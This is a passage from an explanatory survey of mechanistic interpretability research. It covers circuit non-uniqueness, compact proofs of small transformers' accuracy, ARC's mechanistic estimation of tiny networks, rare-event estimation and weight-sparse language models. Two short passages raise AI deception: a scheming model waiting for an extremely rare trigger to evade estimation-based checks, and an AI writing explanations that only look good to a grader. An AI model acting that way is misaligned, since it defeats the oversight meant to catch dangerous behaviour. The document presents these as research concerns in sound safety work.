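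They present their findings as an answer to whether non-uniqueness persists beyond toy models, a question Méloux and colleagues left open. It evidently does for circuits, at least up to this size. But their result makes non-uniqueness less worrying, because people who find different circuits may still agree about what the model is doing. The result doesn't help with the hundreds of interpretations that fitted a single XOR circuit, because those describe different algorithms.

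The closest equivalent of the XOR enumeration in language models is a small pilot study. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example is Simba. This usually made the model prefer "Simba", while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

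Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Across the three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the result needs to be replicated. If it replicates, some of the apparent non-uniqueness comes from answers that were already easy to change.

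He also gives a cautionary example about ablation. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about the particular city.

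Even very sparse models don't seem to rely on a single circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that language models with nearly all weights set to zero still use different circuits for different prompt templates, even though those circuits closely reproduce the models' behaviour.

### What a developer could do with the results

A company has little reason to count circuits. To get a smaller network, it needs only one good circuit, which it can look for by ordinary pruning without listing the alternatives. Extracting the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, and the circuits are partial copies of models anyone can download.

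Unlike an exhaustive count, a fast way to find the smallest circuit for a task could be valuable, because Adolfi and colleagues list pruning for efficiency and better architectures among the proposed uses of interpretability. Their proofs make a fast general method unlikely, but a heuristic that usually works would be enough for a product.

The counting experiments contribute little to such a heuristic. They are more useful to people who want to remove an ability from a model, because they show why deleting one circuit may not be enough. A developer might remove an ability for safety or commercial reasons, but either way the aim is to control what the model does rather than to make it more capable.

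## Proving the accuracy of 151 small transformers

If you understand how a network reaches its answers, you shouldn't have to run it on every input to find out how often it is right. Gross and colleagues used this idea to compare explanations of small transformers without relying on ablation. They turned the explanations into *compact proofs*, mathematical guarantees about a network's accuracy that take less computation to check than running the network on every input. A good explanation should give a short proof (little computation) with a tight bound (a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one).

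The transformers pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. They have one layer with a single attention head and lack the layers of neurons that normally follow attention. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them with different seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, and the models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all possible inputs. The whole project used less than 1,000 hours of CPU time and no GPUs.

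### How the network finds the largest number

The attention head gives each number in the sequence a score, with larger numbers scoring higher, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer would. In the sequence 50, 20, 49, 3, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, the 49 gets nearly all the rest, and the other two get almost none.

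The head then copies what it attends to, so the 50 raises the logit for the answer "50". Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 8,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers ablated the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

They worked this out on one network with standard interpretability methods and then checked it on the other 150.

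### What counts as a proof

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a written argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the computation needed to run the program, and excludes time spent studying the network. The researchers didn't have a computer check the arguments, and they left the rounding errors of computer arithmetic for later work.

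Someone who knows nothing about how a network works can still prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A bound of zero takes no computation, and running the network on half the inputs can prove a bound of up to 50 per cent. An explanation of the network is useful here only if it proves a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" one. These are averages over the 151 networks:

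| Strategy | Computation (FLOPs) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the most shortcuts | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is far more informative than brute force using the same amount of computation, which could check only about four of the 16.8 million sequences.

### How understanding shortens the proof

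In the sequence 5, 30, 12, 20, the largest number is 30, and the last number, 20, matters because the network produces its answer at that position. The 5 and the 12 are distractions. The cubic proof replaces this sequence with simpler ones in which the distractions are identical, such as 5, 30, 5, 20 and 12, 30, 12, 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if a transformer of this kind gets all the simpler versions right, it gets the original right too. This is roughly because attention blends the distractions, and a blend can't do more harm than the worse of the two.

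A simplified sequence contains at most three different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ rather than 64⁴. The saving is much larger for longer sequences. The researchers trained 604 more networks on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, some with numbers up to 127. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

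This step needs surprisingly little understanding of the network. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said it is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and to treat everything else as error. The drawback is that when a simplified sequence fails, the prover has to count the sequences that depend on it as wrong, even if the network gets them right.

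A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it must use more of the explanation. If the largest number is 30, any number below about 26 gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. The researchers therefore treat all such numbers as one case and assume the most harmful value. They leave out sequences in which another number comes too close to the largest, which are about 7 per cent of all sequences.

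The guaranteed accuracy falls further when the prover considers parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds the last number to a logit and another subtracts it, so that the two always cancel. A prover who minimizes each part separately will assume that the last number is 0 in the first and 63 in the second, and so allow for an error of 63 that can never happen. Gross and colleagues found a way to keep most such quantities together, which raised the average guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

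The variants with more shortcuts gave weaker guarantees and saved almost no computation overall. The researchers never found a shortcut for the copying step, so they still had to calculate it in full.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

A guarantee has to hold whatever the unexplained part of a network does, so the prover must give that part the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It is a much harsher test than ordinary ablation, and even a nearly correct explanation can fail it.

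The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern dominates the resulting table: larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, they removed the main patterns and found that the remainder looked like noise. It could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, which is too little to matter much.

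But they had to multiply out the remainders of all four matrices to get the figure of 1.85, and a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work. Their best shortcut gave an error limit of 5.67. Multiplying together the maximum amounts by which each remainder can stretch its input gave 43. A method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97, and a cruder one gave 2,732. The scores for 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so a limit of 2,732 is too loose even to rule out that the network attends to the smallest number.

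The shortcuts are so pessimistic because they allow the errors in each matrix to line up with those in the next in the most harmful way. In practice the errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. To prove that they cancel, you generally have to look at all of them together.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up in a network. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem by itself. Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. Researchers could also give up the guarantee and estimate the effect of the noise, which is closer to the approach of ARC, which funded the project.

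### Brute force as a yardstick

Proving that a network can find the largest of four numbers has little practical use, particularly when researchers can check every input. Brute force gives them the network's exact accuracy and the amount of computation needed to find it without understanding the network. They can then measure how much computation a proof based on an explanation saves, and how far its guaranteed accuracy falls below the exact figure.

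It also shows how much remains unexplained. Someone with no understanding of the network could describe it only by listing 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, about a billion numbers in total. With the explanation behind the cubic proof, only about 16,000 numbers need to be listed.

Gross said in the same interview that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and gradually became a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a method for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism, with accuracy judged by how tight the bound is and simplicity by how short the proof is. The method could be especially useful if AI systems start producing the explanations, because a system might learn to write ones that merely look good to a grader, and a valid proof is much harder to fake.

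There is some evidence that the grades track quality. Among networks given the same kind of proof, those whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern tended to get tighter bounds. In the clearest case, closeness to a single pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks.

However, the grade also depends on the prover's skill. The trick for keeping cancelling quantities together doubled the guarantee without changing the networks. A poor bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, as with the group-operation networks.

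Alignment researchers worried about rare but disastrous behaviour would also want to know which inputs a model could fail on. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent average accuracy leaves room for nearly 800,000 failures and doesn't identify them. Because the proofs split the inputs into cases, a researcher can give more weight to the dangerous ones, but Gross acknowledges that the bounds might then be much worse.

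### Neurons that calculate an area

The networks in the original study had no layers of neurons, and such layers are harder to compress than attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied these layers in the Pizza networks that add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had checked every input to establish what the neurons in these networks produce, but had not established how they produce it.

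Yip and colleagues found that the neurons calculate the area under a curve, using the school method of cutting it into thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its incoming weights correspond to an angle φ, which fixes where the rectangle stands, and its outgoing weights correspond to twice that angle. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

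where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The right-hand side is highest when *c* is the correct answer. A real network has only 512 neurons, but if their angles are spread fairly evenly, the rectangles come close to the true area for every pair of inputs.

A researcher can therefore put an upper limit on the error by looking at the spacing of the angles, without running the network on any input. The true error, found by brute force, was 3 to 5 per cent for the four frequencies in the main network. The proved limits were 48 to 70 per cent, which is more than ten times the true error but still informative, since it is below 100 per cent. Yip and colleagues could not efficiently prove that crowded angles in one place make up for gaps in another. Their limits apply only to this calculation, and don't guarantee that the network answers any particular share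 of questions correctly.

They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires.

The attempt to shorten the proof led to the discovery that the logits of these supposed Pizza networks fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. The Clock formula explains 98 per cent of the variation, compared with 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron, usually at double its main frequency, which supports the right answer where the Pizza method fails. Gross and colleagues had admitted that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, so this result is better evidence that proofs can improve people's understanding of a network as well as measure it.

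Gross had thought that his techniques for limiting errors in matrix multiplication might work only for finding the largest number, but they also worked for modular addition and group operations.

### Attempts on language models

Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which is impractical for a language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a project Gross took part in, proposes a general recipe. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to describe the activations in all of a model's layers as combinations of a small number of features. The recipe uses this description as the explanation and bounds how far the model can depart from it.

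The researchers tried the recipe on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. Automating the proofs removes the manual work, but the error limits still compound from layer to layer. The recipe multiplies each layer's error limit by the most that the next layer could amplify it, then adds the next layer's own error. If each of ten layers could double an error, the limit would grow about a thousandfold.

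The failure did yield a usable measure of what the crosscoder leaves unexplained, which is the part of the error that comes from features interfering with each other. Penalising this interference in training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size.

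Ladner and Althoff (2026) made a narrower claim in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied replacement networks, which are readable substitutes for parts of a language model, and proved limits on how far a replacement can differ from the original. The limits cover only one layer at a time and only inputs close to a given sentence, such as versions with synonyms. In GPT-2, the limits got looser in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the replacements really do get worse and the proofs aren't just too pessimistic.

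When Ladner and Althoff retrained one replacement with verification in mind, the proved limit fell by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly certifies statements about attention for small changes to a single input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) covers small circuits that an automatic solver can check exactly. After attempts to find suitable circuits in existing models failed, it recommends designing models to be verifiable. *BlockCert* (2025) combines certificates for separate blocks into one for a full model, but the combined certificate summarises how the reassembled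 model performs when the researchers replay data through it.

Sampling takes less computation than a proof but gives up certainty. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample to estimate how often an explanation disagrees with a network. It tests the explanation's steps in sequence as well as one by one, because small disagreements can accumulate here too. If each step is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, a sequence of a hundred steps could in principle be wrong on every input. Sampling is practical for much larger networks, but it can easily miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails, which a proof would account for.

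The compounding error that Gross and colleagues found in a one-layer network has also been a problem in larger ones. Their guarantees have not carried over, since none of these projects proves a useful bound on a whole language model's performance over all its inputs. Because the error bounds grow so quickly from layer to layer, worst-case proofs probably won't reach frontier models unless developers train those models to make the proofs easier.

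### Who would want a loose proof?

A company can measure its model's accuracy to within about one percentage point by testing it on 10,000 random inputs. A proof that the accuracy is at least 70 per cent would be of little use to the company, even if somebody could produce one for a commercial model. Guarantees would mainly interest people who can't tolerate rare failures, and would give them assurance rather than a more capable model.

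The explanations behind the proofs are a more plausible source of spillover. For example, knowing that an attention table is nearly a single pattern could help an engineer replace it with something that needs less compute. But engineers can look for such patterns directly and test the smaller model on a sample, without proving anything about the remaining noise.

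## Fully explaining networks with 10 to 432 parameters

A proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. ARC gives up the guarantee of a proof and aims for a good estimate instead. Its collection of test cases, AlgZoo, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied in earnest has 432, and they did not manage to understand it.

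A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a few memory neurons, using the same weights at every step. ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which an ordinary program can do in a few lines. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.8, the answer is the third position.

### What counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a trained network does well means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, a figure deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from examples. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running it on 100 of its million possible inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate combines the 100 observed outputs with an assumed average of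 0 for the rest, which gives 0.0001.

If the network always outputs 1, that answer is terrible until the estimator receives an explanation of why the network does so. ARC accepts this because it worries about models that behave well on every input anyone tries but badly on others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC offers a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

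Crude mechanistic estimates are easy to produce. If all you know about a network is that it selects one of ten positions, you can estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an estimate of a network's average output is to compare it with random sampling. Running the network on *N* random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of the output. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do this, given a suitable explanation that is not much longer than the network's list of weights. In a simple version of the conjecture, the "explanation" could just state the answer. ARC prevents this by adding a random second input, the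 *context*, and requiring good estimates on average over all contexts.

The stricter grade is *surprise accounting*, which counts unexplained coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well, training supplied 40 bits. This standard rules out explanations that are just long lists of separate facts.

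### Ten weights and six regions

The smallest network ARC discusses has two neurons and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network should pick whichever is smaller. It computes

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*Ux*₀)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*Vh*₁ + *Ux*₁)
- logits = *Wh*₂

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the states of the two neurons after each step. *U* holds two weights, and *V* and *W* hold four each. Rescaling the neurons turns *U* into (+1, −1) without changing any answer.

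ARC built a perfect version of the network by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. After the network processes the second number, one neuron holds *x*₁ − *x*₀ and the other holds *x*₀ − *x*₁, with negative values set to zero. Only the neuron with the positive difference is active, so the final weights can determine which number is smaller.

The trained network has the same signs but less tidy values. When *x*₀ is positive, its neurons hold *x*₁ − *ax*₀ and *cx*₀ − *x*₁, where *a* is at most 1 and *c* is at least 1. That creates three regions:

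- If *x*₁ is above *cx*₀, only the first neuron is active, and the network correctly picks *x*₀.
- If *x*₁ is below *ax*₀, only the second is active, and the network correctly picks *x*₁.
- In between, both are active and the answer depends on their balance.

Negative values of *x*₀ give three more regions, with the same pattern. In every region, the difference between the two logits has the form *px*₀ − *qx*₁, with *p* and *q* positive. The four outer regions contain no errors. The two middle regions would also contain none if *p* equalled *q*, and in the trained network *p* and *q* agree to about one part in 2,048.

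This is enough to calculate the error rate. The network should change its answer along the line *x*₁ = *x*₀, but in the middle regions the slope of its line is off by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, that corresponds to an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. Across the two middle regions, the network therefore answers wrongly over a total angle of about 1/2,048 radians, out of 2π for a full circle. The inputs come from a normal distribution and are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and calculating it took far less computation than sampling would.

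ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each weight in *V* is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Whether *p* or *q* is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of *p* and *q* in the two middle regions, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is close to exact. ARC finds it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits, since it probably had to push *p* and *q* together, but nobody measured this. The total could be a little lower, because the four comparisons seem to repeat checks already counted in the first row, since the ratio of *p* to *q* in each outer region is the size of one weight in *V*.

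### Why 32 weights need symmetries

The 32-weight network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. Listing its regions is still possible but already unattractive, because each region checked separately adds to both the computation and the surprise. In the 10-weight network, the sign of *x*₀ and the on-off states of two neurons allow eight patterns, of which six occur. For four neurons and three numbers, the same count gives up to 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 patterns.

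ARC's researchers reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries. In the hand-built 10-weight network, flipping the signs of both inputs and swapping the two neurons gives a mirror image of the original case, so checking the cases where *x*₀ is positive also covers those where it is negative. Symmetries in a trained network hold only roughly. Ignoring the discrepancy makes an estimate less accurate, while calculating it takes more compute.

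ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, each relying on different symmetries, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure than before that this counts as full understanding, but the analysis did let its researchers build a better network of the same kind by hand, which was 99.99 per cent accurate.

### Where the explanation of 432 weights stops

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, the same count allows up to 2¹⁴⁵ patterns. Many of them can't occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, which in a recurrent network is the number of steps. Under surprise accounting, a list of regions becomes too long to be a good explanation well before it reaches that size. If each weight takes 32 bits to store, all 432 take about 14,000 bits, and training can't have supplied more information than that. At one bit per region, a list would exceed this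 limit after about 14,000 regions.

ARC's researchers looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and found five:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats that record, or zero if it doesn't.
- Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one.
- Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same gap, but neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest.

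These are all approximate, and they treat the maximum as zero if every number is negative. At each step, neuron 2 adds its old value to neuron 4's old value to get the previous maximum, and neuron 4 subtracts that maximum from the new number. After the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8, neuron 2 holds 1.2, neuron 4 holds 0 and neuron 7 holds 0.4. Neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, so its maximum is 0.8 and its value is 0.

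These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99 per cent accurate. The trained network has only 16 neurons and is 95.3 per cent accurate, so it must do something different or much rougher. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. It also could not deal with the approximation errors, which get worse for the more complicated neurons.

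ARC regards an explanation based on five neurons with clear roles as incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the 95.3 per cent, though it would be a respectable result in much interpretability research.

### The open challenge

ARC has asked other researchers for a mechanistic method that matches random sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. Sampling with a thousand random runs takes about three million multiplications and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

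Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One fitted neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in those neurons, but the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

The other, Martin Keane, went further. He described the network's state as following a spiral over time, so its angle records when the second-largest number arrived, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number came before or after it. Another commenter asked him to use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then found that the set of active neurons is fairly predictable once the largest number has arrived, so the remaining steps can be combined into a single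 matrix for each pair of positions.

This still doesn't explain the errors. Keane had noticed that the network becomes 100 per cent accurate if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. The errors must therefore come from the other eight numbers, which his formula for the final state leaves out.

ARC had not announced a solution on its blog by late September 2026. Few people seem to have tried to find one, so this may be due more to a lack of attention than to the problem's difficulty.

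### Random networks turned out to be easier

ARC's own later progress has been on untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a multi-layer perceptron's average output without running it on a single input. The method first describes the distribution of all possible inputs using *cumulants*: the mean of each number in the input, the variances and correlations, and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from a normal one. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics.

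There are too many cumulants to track them all, so the method keeps only those up to some order *K*. In a wide random network the rest are small, and the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer. At a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the best version needs about *n* times less computation than sampling. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. It also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

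*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several mathematical problems, again without any learned weights. ARC also opened the random-network problem to the public in June 2026 with a contest, and encouraged entrants to use language models. One entrant, skye_nygaard, cut the squared error to about 37 per cent of the sampling benchmark's by using the same fixed set of inputs for every network. These inputs balance one another better than random ones do. This is a better way of testing networks, but it involves no understanding of the particular network, so the result fits poorly with ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods will win. A second phase, with wider and shallower networks, closed to entries on 17 October.

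Training breaks the assumption behind cumulant propagation, because it can make particular high-order statistics important. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, but ARC doesn't have a way to do this yet. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that trained networks remain challenging "even for tiny models". Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

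### If 432 weights are too many

ARC sees networks this small as a hurdle to clear before language models, which seems right if the goal is complete understanding. Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so a full explanation of one would have to include how it does this. But a larger network isn't necessarily harder to estimate than this small one.

Some of the difficulty of explaining the 432-weight network may come from its being narrow and recurrent. Cumulant propagation gets more accurate as layers get wider, because many small effects average out, and on very narrow networks tracking more statistics can make it worse. This network has only 16 neurons, so the details of each one matter. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random perceptrons, because reusing the same weights allows more structure to arise by chance. A transformer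 has different weights in each layer, although it reuses all of them for every token when it writes a long answer.

People may also have to give up on understanding the explanation themselves. ARC imagines explanations in a formal language, as unreadable as the network's weights and perhaps as long, which an algorithm would use to produce estimates. If building one took as much compute as training the network, ARC would consider the doubling well worth it to avoid catastrophe. Keane's spirals and ARC's own leave-one-out maximums would then be practice for developing a method that doesn't need human-readable descriptions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), instead turned from full reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress.

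Failure to fully explain a network with 432 weights is strong evidence against claims that researchers can already fully explain a large model by finding and naming its features. It is weaker evidence about automated methods, which nobody has gotten to work on trained networks of any interesting size.

### Estimating rare behaviour

ARC ultimately wants to estimate how often a model does something too rare to turn up in tests (*low probability estimation*), rather than its average accuracy, which sampling already measures well. In ARC's simplest example, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find the joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them together.

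The example also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the explanation. If the three events always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues got promising results on random networks. They used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs to estimate probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695, with a typical error below 30 per cent. At such low probabilities, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Earlier experiments on trained transformers with one to four layers went less well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling but lost to smarter ways of choosing inputs.

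Even an accurate estimate might not be reassuring. In *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi objects that a scheming model could wait for an extremely rare trigger, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has factorised. The estimated probability of disaster would be tiny and correct until somebody found the factors.

Many people besides alignment researchers would want estimates of rare failures that take little compute. Makers of self-driving cars and aircraft controllers have to show that accidents are very unlikely, and insurers have to price the risk. AI developers could also train on the estimates, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest could make training much more efficient when rare events account for most of the loss. Their methods require a mathematical description of the inputs, so they suggest applying them to board games,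 formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. AI companies have commercial reasons to care about the last two.

When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate one with 16, training was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. The same outside critique therefore overstates what the random-network result can do so far when it calls it as much a capability advance as a safety one. But if ARC's programme succeeded, companies could have a practical use for it, which they don't have for checking a 10-weight network region by region. A method that satisfies the matching sampling principle on trained networks would, by definition, need no more compute than the sampling that companies already do.

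## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

ARC tries to explain networks produced by ordinary training. Gao and colleagues instead changed the training so that the network would have far fewer connections to explain. They wanted to avoid *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections, which would be easier to understand.

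### Training with few connections

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written. Each training step begins with an ordinary update, which can change every weight, including those that are currently zero. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight that was zero can therefore become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

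The network starts out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero, and added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the network wouldn't use its few remaining weights to memorise common pairs.

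Making a network sparser without changing its total size made it worse at predicting code but shrank its circuits. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller, probably in part because each neuron then had fewer connections.

### Cutting the model down to one task

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. It might have to close a list with one bracket or two, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string, since the two take different commands.

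For each task, a second optimisation searches for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. It puts an on-off switch on every *node*, which can be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the *residual stream* (the running list of numbers that the layers share). The search rewards correct answers and penalises each node left on. It replaces the value of each node that is off with that node's average over the training text, a method called *mean ablation*. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

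Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

Even a small circuit may be hard for people to understand, so the researchers also interpreted three by hand, spending roughly a day on each. They picked tasks whose circuits looked simple.

### How the model closes a string

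A Python string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotes. It is positive for an opening quote of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same layer classifies them. It is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the detector's signal to find the opening quote, ignoring the text in between.
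4. The head copies the classifier's signal from there to the end of the string. A positive signal makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels that do this work have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. The six channels in the circuit for counting brackets, however, have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

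When Gao and colleagues announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede in the paper that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

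### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A sparse network has to be much larger than a dense one to match it, counting the weights set to zero, and ordinary hardware multiplies by those zeros too. If only a thousandth of the weights are nonzero, skipping the zeros would cut the number of multiplications by a factor of a thousand.

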